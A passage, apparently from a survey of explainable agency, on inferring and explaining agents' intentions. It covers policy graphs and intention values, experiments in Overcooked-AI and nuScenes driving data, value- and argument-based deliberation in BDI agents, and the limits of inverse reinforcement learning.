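They define a desire d as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is the region of states in which the agent could fulfil the desire and a_d is the action that would fulfil it. For the desire to recharge, S_d contains every state in which the battery is low and the robot is at the dock, and a_d is docking. The observer can check how often the agent is in S_d and how often it then does a_d. If the robot is often at the dock with a low battery but never docks, the hypothesis that it desires to recharge is wrong.

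Agents spend little of their time in such states, so this check leaves most behaviour unexplained. The *intention value* covers the rest. It is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire, starting from any state s:

I_d(s) = Σ P(a_d | last state of seq) × P(seq)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions, seq, that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. The probability of a sequence is the product of its steps:

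P(seq) = Π P(s_{t+1} | a_t, s_t) × P(a_t | s_t)

There can be infinitely many sequences, because an agent may go round in circles before it acts. The algorithm therefore works backwards:

1. Set I_d(s) to zero for every state.
2. For each state in S_d, add P(a_d|s), the probability that the agent fulfils the desire there and then.
3. Pass each addition back to every state that can lead there, multiplied by the probability of that move. If the earlier state is itself in S_d, count only moves made by actions other than a_d.
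4. Keep passing additions back until they fall below a small cut-off, ε, usually 0.0001.

The exception in step 3 keeps the result a probability. Without it, a robot that docks, leaves and docks again would be counted twice, and the total would be the expected number of dockings, which can exceed 1.

The cut-off saves computing time, but it also affects the value of I_d(s). If every state led to ten equally likely successors, each five-step route would have a probability of 0.00001 and the algorithm would ignore it. Together, though, many such routes could make up most of the total. An agent that repeatedly serves soup will eventually serve again from almost any state, so without a cut-off its intention to serve would be close to 1 nearly all the time. In practice, I_d(s) indicates whether the agent will probably fulfil the desire soon, and what counts as soon depends partly on ε.

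A listener may also make too much of a low probability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let the listener set a *commitment threshold*, C, and ascribe an intention only where I_d(s) ≥ C. Two metrics show the effect of a given threshold:

- The *attributed intention probability* is the share of observations in which the agent has an ascribed intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat it as a measure of how interpretable the behaviour is.
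- The *expected intention* is the average of I_d(s) over those observations, weighted by how often each state occurs. They treat it as a measure of how reliable the explanations are.

To combine several desires into one overall score, they take the highest intention value in each state.

### A robot and its dock

Consider a robot with a low battery, which can be in the room (A), at the dock (B) or flat. At the dock it docks with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns to the room. From the room it reaches the dock half the time and otherwise runs flat. The two intention values depend on each other:

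I_d(B) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I_d(A)

I_d(A) = 0.5 × I_d(B)

The solution is I_d(B) = 0.889 and I_d(A) = 0.444. The backward algorithm reaches the same values in steps. It gives the dock 0.8 and passes half of that, 0.4, to the room. One fifth of the 0.4 goes back to the dock as a further 0.08, which accounts for runs in which the robot leaves the dock, returns and then docks. The next additions are 0.04 to the room and 0.008 to the dock, and later ones soon fall below the cut-off.

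Suppose that the room, the dock and "flat" make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the observations. The threshold then has the following effect:

| C | Where the robot has an ascribed intention to dock | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Nowhere | 0% | None |
| 0.5 | At the dock | 30% | 0.889 |
| 0.4 | At the dock and in the room | 80% | 0.611 |

At C = 0.4 the observer can explain most of what the robot does. But if the observer says, while the robot is in the room, that it intends to dock, that claim will be wrong more often than right. An inspector would probably choose the higher threshold, though the lower one might be acceptable to someone who only wants a rough idea of what the robot is trying to do.

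Both metrics come from the same counts as the graph. An expected intention of 0.889 means that the robot would dock 88.9% of the time if the graph were an accurate model. The figure alone does not show that the prediction holds in new runs, and the true rate could differ if the Markov assumption fails.

### Asking what, why and how

Once the intention values are in place, the software can answer three questions about any state in the graph.

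**"What do you intend to do?"** The answer lists every desire whose intention value is at least C, with its probability.

**"Why would you take this action?"** If the agent has no ascribed intention in the state, the software gives no reason and treats the action as unintentional, at least in relation to the desires on the observer's list. Otherwise it calculates how far the action raises each ascribed intention on average:

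Expected increase = Σ P(s'|a,s) × I_d(s') − I_d(s), summed over the possible next states s'

If the result is positive, the answer is that the action furthers desire d. If not, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket for the money. The software therefore also works out how likely the action is to raise the intention value, and how high the value would then be.

At C = 0.4, the robot's move from the room towards the dock counts as a gamble. It has an even chance of raising the intention value from 0.444 to 0.889 and an even chance of reducing it to zero, so the expected increase is exactly zero. Returning from the dock to the room lowers the value from 0.889 to 0.444, which a wish to recharge cannot explain.

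The zero follows from the definition. Outside S_d, the intention value is an average over everything the agent does in that state, so an action scores well only if it is better than the agent's usual behaviour there. If the agent always takes the right action, that action scores zero. In an example from the preprint, an agent in a cooking game is holding a dish in front of finished soup and has an intention of 0.82 to serve. The explanation for why it picks up the soup is that doing so has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in that intention. This gives the correct purpose, but the small increase makes an obviously sensible step look almost pointless.

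**"How do you plan to do it?"** The simpler of two algorithms assumes that everything goes well. From each state it moves to the observed successor with the highest intention value, until it reaches a state in S_d, where it adds the final action. It keeps the answer short by reporting only the predicates that change at each step. For the robot in the room, the plan is to go to the dock and then dock.

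The other algorithm samples possible futures at random in proportion to their observed frequency. It records a success when a path reaches S_d and a failure when the intention value drops below C, so the listener also learns what could go wrong. It slightly overestimates success, because it counts reaching S_d as a success even if the agent might not act there. At C = 0.4, half the sampled paths from the room would succeed, although the robot docks only 44.4% of the time.

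In Malle's scheme, the answers to "what" and "why" are reasons, and the answer to "how" describes enabling factors. None of these answers gives the causal history behind a desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave that for later work, reasoning that the listener proposed the desire and should already see why an agent might have it.

### Cooks and waiters in Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two agents make onion soup in a small kitchen. An agent can move in four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of it. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 ticks of the game clock. An agent then scoops the soup into a dish and delivers it to a service tile. Only the delivery earns points, and both agents receive them.

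They used two kitchens, Simple and Random 0. Simple is so cramped that the agents often collide. In Random 0, a counter separates the agents, and the one on the left has to pass supplies across because it can't reach the pots or the service tile.

Three pairs of agents played in each kitchen. PPO1 and PPO2 learnt together by proximal policy optimisation, a common form of trial-and-error training. HAg imitates recordings of human players, and its partner HPPO learnt to work with it. The baseline pairs PPO2 with an agent that acts at random. The researchers stopped training before the agents reached their best play, so that the method would be tested on some erratic behaviour. The table gives the mean reward over 500 episodes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

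| Blue agent and green agent | Simple | Random 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO1 and PPO2 | 387.9 (25.3) | 395.0 (54.4) |
| HPPO and HAg | 251.3 (31.6) | 108.0 (46.5) |
| Random agent and PPO2 | 21.6 (16.7) | 7.6 (6.0) |

The policy graphs came from 1,500 observed episodes of up to 400 steps each. The predicates described what the agent was holding, the state of each pot, the next move towards each kind of item, what the partner was holding and which direction the partner was in. The observers proposed three kinds of desire: to start cooking by putting an onion in an empty pot, to cook by adding an onion to a pot that already had one or two, and to serve soup.

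With C at 0.5, the graphs showed a division of labour in Simple. In both trained pairs, the green agent mostly cooked and the blue agent mostly served, probably because two cooks would have got in each other's way. PPO1 and PPO2 never did each other's job, while HAg occasionally served. Cooking earned no points in itself, so the observers could not have inferred this arrangement from the scoring rules. They still had to think of cooking as a desire before the graphs could show which agents had it.

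Neither metric is informative without the other. In the preprint's version of the experiment, the agents that specialised in serving had an ascribed intention only about 15% of the time in Simple, though they usually fulfilled it. The random agent also had a high expected intention, because it occasionally reached positions from which aimless moves would probably fulfil a desire, though these made up less than 0.1% of its observations. Using the threshold alone would have meant ascribing an intention to an agent that was pursuing nothing, so a separate test is needed to determine whether an ascribed desire is the agent's real reason.

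The results for Random 0 show why a low score does not prove that an agent is irrational. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could ascribe some intention to PPO1 77% of the time, with an expected intention of 91%. HPPO scored much lower because HAg kept it waiting for onions about 80% of the time. The researchers could ascribe no intentions to the two green agents, because all three kinds of desire required a pot or the service tile. A desire to put onions on the counter would presumably have explained much of what these agents did.

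#### State 11

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate the answers with state 11, a fairly common state in HPPO's graph for Simple. HPPO is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its partner is to the south-west. With C at 0.5, the only intention ascribed to HPPO is to serve, with a value of 0.505. Interacting with the pot raises this value by 0.08 on average. The plan is to pick up the soup, turn right, go down and deliver it, and the intention value rises along the way to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1.

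It seems odd that an agent holding a dish, with soup in front of it, is almost as likely to give up as to continue. The researchers looked further into the graph and found a reason. The partner, HAg, is close to the dishes and may be about to take one, as it often does. If HPPO then takes the soup, HAg is stuck with an empty dish and stops cooking, so HPPO often abandons the delivery and lets HAg serve. The software's three answers included a suspiciously low number but not this explanation, which people had to work out. At a threshold of 0.51, the software would have ascribed no intention.

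#### Finding what the desires leave out

Plotting the intention values over time shows where an explanation is missing. The preprint distinguishes long stretches with no ascribed intention from stretches in which an intention rises but is not fulfilled. Either pattern may mean that the observer has overlooked a desire, that the predicates merge situations the agent treats differently, or that the agent is behaving badly. An intention may also fail because another one took priority.

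In one run of HPPO in Random 0, no intention appeared between about steps 200 and 280. Both pots contained soup and HPPO could do nothing useful without a dish, but HAg kept filling the counter with onions. Shortly afterwards, HPPO was holding soup next to the service tile, with an onion on the counter in front of it. Instead of delivering the soup, it alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning around until the run ended. The graph did not contain this state because nothing like it had occurred in the recordings. The researchers suggest that HPPO had learnt to keep the counter clear of onions and had never met one there while holding soup. The method led them to a real fault, but the diagnosis is their own, and they did not test it by retraining the agent.

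### A car in traffic

Overcooked has simple rules and a few kinds of object. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to city streets, using 830 recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes made for research on self-driving cars. Each recording lasts about twenty seconds and contains forty frames. The results show that the method can describe real traffic, but they provide little evidence about how any self-driving system behaves, because people drove the cars that recorded the scenes.

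Eleven predicates described each state, including the car's speed, steering and position in its lane, and whether there was a crosswalk, stop sign, traffic light, pedestrian or cyclist ahead. The researchers also wrote rules to convert speed, acceleration and steering into actions such as "brake" or "accelerate and turn right". They extended the definition of a desire so that any of several actions could fulfil it, and they listed safe desires, such as keeping in lane or braking for a pedestrian, alongside unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. With C at 0.5, Montese and colleagues report these figures, among others:

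| Desire | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Brake or stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The top line is less impressive than it looks, because lane keeping was the only desire that came up often and its definition is broad. A car that is moving forward in its lane and not about to turn fulfils the desire by going straight, accelerating or braking. Adding the unsafe desires to the safe ones raises the total by only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly every time the car had an ascribed unsafe intention, it also had a safe one, presumably to stay in its lane.

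The figures for unsafe desires are also hard to interpret. A car counts as ignoring a stop sign if it is moving near one, with no traffic light to follow, and does anything other than brake or stop. By that definition, a driver who holds a steady speed for half a second and then brakes has fulfilled the desire to ignore the sign. The 3.2% may include some real violations, but someone would have to watch the scenes to find out. nuScenes also does not record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. The intention to stop at one had an expected value of 83.6%, and they attribute most of the remainder to green lights.

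At night, the car was never ascribed an intention to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may have been poor, that the labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. Poor vision seems the least likely explanation, because drivers who missed signs that were in the data would have driven past them, and the graph would have shown this as ignoring the signs.

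The researchers also queried the graph about a single scene, in which another vehicle cuts in from the far left without signalling while the car is changing lanes. At frame 14, before the intrusion, the car's intention to keep its lane is 0.993. By frame 20 the car has almost stopped, and the only intention ascribed to it is to change lanes to the right, at 0.589. According to the graph, it would do this by accelerating and turning right.

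The driver braked. When the researchers queried the software for the reason, it returned that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of an expected increase of 0.008. Anyone watching would say that the driver braked to avoid a crash, but the software could not give that explanation because avoiding a crash was not on the list of desires. It returned the closest desire on the list instead. The tiny increase should at least make a careful reader doubt the explanation. Montese and colleagues conclude that the list needs more desires, such as obstacle avoidance and emergency braking.

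In the same scene, the graph showed the intention to change lanes to the left later than the recording did. The researchers traced the delay to a fault in the data. The nuScenes map is missing a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road, so the discretiser described the car's position wrongly.

### What the observer has to supply

Hand-made predicates are harder to manage in more complicated worlds. The driving predicates allow 122,880 combinations of values, and the 830 recordings contain only about 33,000 frames. Most combinations will never occur, but the ones that matter most, such as a cyclist swerving at a junction, are also likely to be rare, and a probability based on three or four cases is unreliable. Fewer predicates would give larger counts but would merge situations that a good driver would treat differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that images are difficult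 to reduce to predicates and that reducing a game like chess to them would lose essential information.

A person also has to supply the desires. Software could search for actions that an agent performs consistently, but it might pick up accidental regularities, and the listener would still have to guess why anyone would want to perform those actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that adding desires does no harm, since it explains more states without making the explanations less reliable, but this holds only if the desires are specific. A desire to "take some action or other" would get a perfect score on both metrics and explain nothing, and the broad definition of lane keeping has some of the same problem. The experiments cover only desires that a particular action fulfils, not desires to maintain a condition, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

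The graph also cannot support reasoning about actions that the agent never took. In the coffee example, the designer's tree contained the shop whether or not the agent ever went there, but a policy graph contains only what happened. An observer can ask why the agent would take each of two actions in a state and compare the answers, but the graph has no counts for an action the agent never tried in that state.

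Even for actions the agent did take, the counts may mislead. Suppose the robot leaves its dock only when a warning light indicates a fault, and the predicates omit the light. The graph will make docking seem possible on those occasions, when it would have failed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose having an agent deliberately try neglected actions, which would help to separate the effects of an action from the circumstances in which the agent usually chooses it. This requires access to the environment, which outside observers often lack.

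Neither team has tested its explanations on people. The attributed intention probability may serve as a measure of interpretability, but it measures how often the software has an answer, not whether people understand it. A passenger might not know what to make of a 0.2 probability of an expected increase of 0.411. Montese and colleagues plan to study how the explanations affect non-experts' trust.

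## Why did the agent pursue one desire rather than another?

A policy graph can show that a robot intends to recharge and how it will reach its dock, without explaining why it did not clean the bedroom first. In the cooking game, the software could not explain why HPPO so often gave up serving soup. A BDI agent does a little better because its explanation may include what Winikoff calls a valuing, which states a preference but not the reasons for it.

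An agent may also pass over a desire for reasons unrelated to its importance. Agiollo and Omicini describe the filter in a BDI agent as a check on which desires are achievable given the agent's beliefs, so the robot may have skipped the bedroom because it believed the door was locked. Or the robot may already have been committed to something else. According to *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013), an agent's existing intentions give it problems to deliberate about and rule out options that conflict with them. A robot that has set aside its remaining charge for the kitchen will therefore leave the bedroom dirty.

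### The ladder of intentions

The answer to one "why" question tends to raise another question. The robot turned left because that was the next step in its plan. It had the plan because it wanted to recharge, and it wanted to recharge first because its battery would not have lasted through the bedroom. *Ladder of intentions* (2025), by Gimenez-Abalos, Adrian Tormos and colleagues, sorts such chains of answers into levels that should fit any agent, including those that learn or are built from language models.

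Each level has statements and a procedure that uses them. The statements on the first level are percepts, such as "battery low". A statement about percepts and actions, such as "driving forward from the hall leads to the dock", belongs on the second. In general, a statement that refers to something on one level belongs at least one level higher. Each procedure, applied to the statements on its own level, produces the procedure below it:

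action = I₁(S₁)

I₁ = I₂(S₂)

I₂ = I₃(S₃)

Here S stands for statements and I for procedures, and I₁ is the agent's policy. The series ends with a procedure that the designer fixed. The framework calls all these procedures intentions because each is a means to the one above it. This is a much wider sense of the word than commitment to a desire.

The table places two household robots on the ladder. One is a BDI agent. The other uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state.

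| Level | BDI robot | Q-learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which action? | Given "battery low, in the room", the current plan yields "drive to the dock" | Given the same percept, the learnt policy yields "drive to the dock" |
| 2. Which plan or policy? | Given beliefs about what each action does, the planner supplies a plan for recharging | Given estimates such as "driving to the dock with a low battery is worth 0.7", a rule picks the highest and occasionally tries a random action |
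| 3. Which aim? | Given its priorities, the filter commits the robot to recharging before cleaning | Given how settled the estimates are, a schedule sets how often to try random actions |

The BDI robot has priorities that software can report. The Q-learning robot stores no comparison of recharging with cleaning, because its designer combined both in a single reward, perhaps ten points for a clean room and five for docking. The only explanation available for its choice to recharge is the estimate of 0.7, which could stand for a large reward that it will probably miss or a small one that is nearly certain. To find out how much cleaning matters relative to recharging, a person has to look at the reward the designer chose.

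A listener can ask three questions about the procedure on any level:

1. **What was it for?** The answer is the procedure one level up. The robot followed this plan in order to recharge.
2. **Which beliefs supported it?** The answer comes from the statements one level up. The robot believed that the hall was clear.
3. **Where did those beliefs come from?** The answer lies in what the agent perceived and did on lower levels, together with the method that turned this experience into a belief. The robot had driven through the hall that morning.

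The same three questions apply to the robot's choice to recharge rather than clean. It made this choice to satisfy its priorities. It believed the battery would run out in the bedroom, and had learnt this when the battery ran out there the day before.

This gives researchers a common set of questions for agents that work very differently, so they can compare explanation methods and reuse studies of what listeners find helpful. It doesn't supply the answers, and it adds little for an agent whose upper levels never change, since any division of a fixed history into levels is fairly arbitrary. In 2024, Gimenez-Abalos thought policy graphs had dealt with the two lowest levels and described the third, deliberation, as work in progress. It was still in progress when his colleague Sara Montese took it up in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026).

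### Choosing by values

Agents that deliberate explicitly are easier to question if they deliberate about something meaningful. But often a programmer has just listed the plans in order of priority. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) replaces this fixed order with a calculation based on values. Its example is a care robot that has to provide a meal for an elderly person, and the values are the user's wishes, health, wealth and sustainability.

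Each value *v* has a target, T(v), and a current level, S(v), which falls over time if nothing is done for it. Its current importance is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

The salience, sal(v, g), is how relevant the value is to the goal *g*. The function *f* turns the shortfall into a degree of urgency. In the example, *f* squares the shortfall and counts anything above the target as zero, so one large shortfall is worse than two half as large. The robot chooses the course of action that leaves the lowest total across all values.

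The table shows how each meal changes the four levels, and then the totals for two evenings. All targets are 100 and all saliences are equal. The first evening comes from the paper, and its levels are 110 for wishes, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The second is invented. The user has eaten well and saved money but has had nothing he likes for weeks, so the levels are 20 for wishes, 100 for health, 120 for wealth and 100 for sustainability.

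| Meal | Wishes | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total, first evening | Total, second evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 | **3,609** |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 | 3,650 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | **6,554** | 4,900 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 | 5,725 |

The robot's priorities differ between the evenings although nobody has changed a target. On the second evening, it could explain that it chose pizza because the user's wishes were far below their target, and the local shop because he had money to spare, so the higher price did not matter.

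Cranefield and colleagues report that on the first evening their software chose the local pizza, but the frozen meal is clearly better by their own formula. The pizza's only advantage is that the user likes it more, and the satisfaction of his wishes is already above its target. Either the printed figures or the reported choice must be wrong. This does not count against the method, but a user told only that pizza best served his values could not notice the mistake.

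Cranefield and colleagues argue that values make an agent easier to predict, because a few values can explain many unrelated decisions. For example, a person who wants to lose weight might still eat cake on his birthday, but walk to the shop to buy it instead of driving. Health affects both choices, and someone who knows he values it can guess his other decisions.

They implemented plan selection but left the explanations to future work. Their software converts a goal-plan tree into constraints and passes these to a standard solver, which took about a quarter of a second on the meal scenario. They tested only this scenario, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large agent.

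It also chooses between ways of achieving a goal the robot already has, here feeding the user. Cranefield and colleagues distinguish this from choosing which intention to work on next. A designer could presumably use the same calculation to choose between preparing a meal and reminding the user to take his pills, if both were options under a common goal. The designer would have to supply the numbers for these options too, and the robot could not explain why a frozen meal adds ten points to health rather than five.

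### Choosing by argument

An agent can also choose between goals by weighing reasons that it stores as formal arguments. An argument consists of beliefs that support a conclusion, and it attacks another argument if it gives a reason to reject that argument. The agent looks for an acceptable set of arguments, which do not attack one another and can answer attacks from arguments outside the set.

In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents* (2023), Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues use arguments to decide how far a goal progresses. A goal starts as *active*, which is roughly a desire, and can become *pursuable*, then *chosen*, then *executive*, which is roughly an intention. It needs an acceptable argument at each stage. It can move back if it becomes impossible to achieve, if it conflicts with other goals, or if the agent no longer prefers it. The stages follow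 a model by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri. They separate reasons that a single filtering step would combine, so a listener can find out whether the agent never wanted something, thought it impossible or preferred something else.

In their example, an agent can take a man to hospital or send him to a shelter. Suppose one argument is that he is injured and so should go to hospital, and another is that he can walk and so should go to the shelter. These two arguments attack each other. A third argument, that his leg is broken, attacks the claim that he can walk. The agent accepts the first and third arguments. It explains that it chose the hospital because the man is injured, and that it rejected the argument for the shelter because his leg is broken.

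*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) defines explanations in much this way. The agent accepts an argument either because nothing attacks it or because accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. If the agent did not know about the broken leg, two sets of arguments would be acceptable, one for the hospital and one for the shelter. In the paper's terms, each choice would then be *credulously* justified, because it appears in one acceptable set, but not *sceptically* justified, because it does not appear in both. The agent could defend taking the man to hospital, but it could not explain why it had not sent him to the shelter. Like Bratman's chooser between equally attractive options, it would need some other way to decide.

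Values can explain why an agent pursued one desire rather than another. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022), an ordinary argument supports a plan because it achieves the goal, and a blocking argument objects to that plan, for instance because it would set back a value. For example, a plan for a man to go to a shelter might be rejected because it would endanger his health, even though he could walk there.

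Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues have the agent save the arguments from each stage, including those that lost. It can then give a partial explanation, which uses only an acceptable set of arguments, or a complete one, which uses all the arguments and the attacks between them. Someone who asks "Why not the shelter?" will probably need some of the arguments that lost. The researchers prove that every change in a goal's status has an argument supporting it. Their simulator, ArgAgent, explained why the hospital goal became active. They describe its wording as very understandable but report no test with users.

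### Could the agent have done it?

An opaque agent leaves no record of comparing its desires, so an observer can see only its choices and their results. The intention value I_d(s) combines choices and results, so Montese points out that a high value may mean that the agent is strongly inclined to fulfil the desire, that the desire is easy to fulfil, or both. To separate inclination from ease, she proposes the *potential intention*, PI_d(s), which is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire.

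For states in which the agent cannot yet fulfil the desire, the difference comes down to this:

I_d(s) = Σ P(a|s) × Σ P(s'|a,s) × I_d(s'), where the first sum runs over the actions and the second over the next states

PI_d(s) = the highest value, over the actions a, of Σ P(s'|a,s) × PI_d(s')

The potential intention replaces the agent's usual mix of actions with the best available one, but keeps the same probabilities for how the world responds.

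The robot in the room (A) had an intention value of 0.444 for docking, mainly because it reached the dock only half the time. It may have driven to the dock only half the time and otherwise kept cleaning until its battery was empty, or it may have always set off for the dock but got stuck on a rug half the time.

| | Hesitant robot | Unlucky robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to reach the dock from the room | Half the time | Always |
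| Succeeds when it tries | Always | Half the time |
| Intention value, I_d(A) | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Potential intention, PI_d(A) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intention value as a share of the potential | 44.4% | 88.9% |

The unlucky robot achieves most of what is possible, so its owner should move the rug. It falls short of the rest because it occasionally leaves the dock without docking. The hesitant robot could always recharge if it chose to, so its owner should look at its priorities.

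*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a related but stricter test for agents that know their environment perfectly and act optimally. Such an agent intends to reach a set of states only if, wherever it starts, no other policy would give it a better chance of getting there. Neither robot would pass. Even the unlucky one, which most people would say was trying to dock, has a 0.444 chance of docking when it could have had 0.5. A robot that stopped to sweep up crumbs on the way would also fail if this slightly increased its risk of running out of charge. Comparing the intention value with the potential allows for such lapses and compromises, but someone then has to decide how large a gap shows a lack of interest.

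The potential may also be too optimistic, because it relies on the most successful action in the graph. If the robot once took a short cut past the stairs and happened to arrive safely, the graph will show a 100% success rate for the short cut. A robot that sensibly avoids the stairs will then look as if it doesn't much want to recharge. The risk is greatest for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and an agent with firm priorities will rarely have tried the alternatives.

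Potential intention is so far a proposal. Montese describes it as ongoing work in a three-page summary of her doctoral research and reports no experimental results. She also plans to use it to find actions that serve an agent's desires badly and correct them in the graph.

### Desires that help or hinder each other

The hesitant robot may have had a good reason to keep cleaning. To find out, an observer has to consider several of its desires together. Montese writes that she knows of no method in the field that answers questions about how an agent reasons with several intentions. This seems fair for opaque agents, but it is too strong for agents with explicit goals, because Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' agents can explain why one goal advanced and another did not.

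Montese plans to draw a graph of how an agent's intentions affect one another. Two intentions are *independent* if pursuing one doesn't affect the other, and they *conflict* if pursuing one hinders the other. One *facilitates* the other if pursuing it helps. An intention can hinder another that would help it. If a robot has a low battery, cleaning the bedroom first may leave it unable to reach the dock and recharge, but recharging first helps it clean the bedroom. With a full battery, cleaning would hardly affect its chance of reaching the dock.

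An observer could perhaps measure these relations with potential intentions. Suppose the robot's potential for docking falls from 1 to 0.3 if it starts cleaning the bedroom first, while its potential for cleaning the bedroom rises from 0.4 to 0.9 if it docks first. Recharging first is better for both desires, so an observer couldn't infer from the order that the robot cares more about its battery than about the bedroom.

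Montese gives the example of a car that is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in. She imagines the car explaining that it had intended to change lanes and stay safe, had believed it could do both, and had put safety first once it detected the other vehicle. She wants this kind of answer from the third level of the ladder. Adding collision avoidance to the list of desires should let a policy graph give the right purpose for the braking, but the software would still need a way to recognise that the two desires had been compatible and then came into conflict.

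Programmers of BDI agents have studied conflicts for longer because, as *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) notes, such agents can pursue several intentions in parallel. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) reviews the causes of conflict that earlier researchers identified. Iyad Rahwan and Leila Amgoud counted two desires as conflicting if the beliefs that support them contradict each other. Others held that desires conflict when they compete for limited resources such as time and money. The distinction is useful in an explanation because it shows whether more resources would resolve the conflict. A bigger battery would let the robot clean both rooms, but it wouldn't let the robot treat the same door as both open and locked.

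When agents state their intentions explicitly, software can detect some of these conflicts before the agents act. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) describes a software layer that stores the current intentions of all the agents in a plant, checks them against one another and explains any conflict to an operator in ordinary language. The layer may also suggest a solution, such as delaying a batch or letting the temperature rise more slowly, which a person or the agent concerned can accept or reject. The paper only sketches a further part, which would infer intentions from what the machines do and compare them with the declared ones.

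### Priorities that change with the situation

Even a complete record of an agent's choices may not reveal its priorities. If the robot always has enough charge to clean both rooms and return to its dock, it will behave the same way whichever of these it ranks first. The ranking affects behaviour only when desires conflict. For a car, the most important conflicts are emergencies, which are rare in any set of recordings.

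When a conflict does occur, several explanations may fit the choice, because an observer sees what the agent chose but not the value's salience, target or current level. In Cranefield and colleagues' formula, a value with a salience of 4 and a shortfall of 10 has an importance of 400, and so does a value with a salience of 1 and a shortfall of 20. If the value is health, the first case could be a robot that always cares a great deal about it, and the second a robot that cares less but has neglected it lately. The two robots might choose the same meal tonight and different ones next week.

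The current level is especially troublesome because it depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the care robot serves pizza only when the user has gone a week without it, and the policy graph's predicates describe what is in the kitchen but not the last week's meals. The same state will then sometimes lead to pizza and sometimes to a frozen meal. In the graph, the robot will seem to serve pizza one day in seven for no reason, much like a Q-learning agent trying a random action. The potential intention to serve pizza would be close to 1 every day, which would correctly show that the robot could have served it, but not why it did so on Friday.

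A predicate for the number of days since the last pizza would distinguish the two cases, but an observer would first have to suspect that this number mattered.

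## When is an ascribed desire the agent's real reason?

An observer with the right predicates can still ascribe the wrong desire. Suppose a policy graph shows that a household robot with a low battery nearly always ends up at its dock. The robot may want to recharge, it may want something else at the dock, or it may arrive there as a by-product of another task. The intention value I_d(s) is equally high in all these cases, because it measures only how likely the robot is to fulfil the proposed desire.

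### Opposite desires, same behaviour

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which scores what an agent does, and looks for a policy that earns as much as possible. The inverse problem starts from the policy and looks for the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the observer has to infer two unknowns at once. One is the reward, R. The other is the *planner*, p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees only their joint result, the policy π:

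p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. The table gives four for a robot that always heads for its dock when its battery is low.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the actions that earn the most | +1 for recharging, −1 for running flat |
| Anti-rational: chooses the actions that earn the least | −1 for recharging, +1 for running flat |
| Indifferent: heads for the dock whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
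| Greedy: chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for anything else |

The second pair produces the same policy because reversing the planner cancels out reversing the reward: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Watching the robot in more homes would not reveal whether it is rational or anti-rational, since both kinds of robot would act alike in every home.

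Preferring the simplest pair doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, because it adds only two minus signs. The indifferent and greedy pairs are among the simplest possible, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a believable account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify the person's errors in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay for something, and this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs assume a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code. Ordinary languages meet that condition, so simplicity alone can't rule out the anti-rational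 robot.

Yet people judge one another's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone.

Policy graphs rely on such an assumption too. If a desire is an outcome that the agent is disposed to bring about, the anti-rational robot desires to recharge, whatever its reward. This answer is good enough for predicting the robot but not for improving it, because a robot with the second reward and a better planner would run its battery flat. The definition also counts consistent mistakes as desires. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this, since failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean wanting to fail.

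### What behaviour can identify

Later research assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses, and works out how much about the reward is still uncertain. A common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which an agent usually picks the better actions but sometimes errs:

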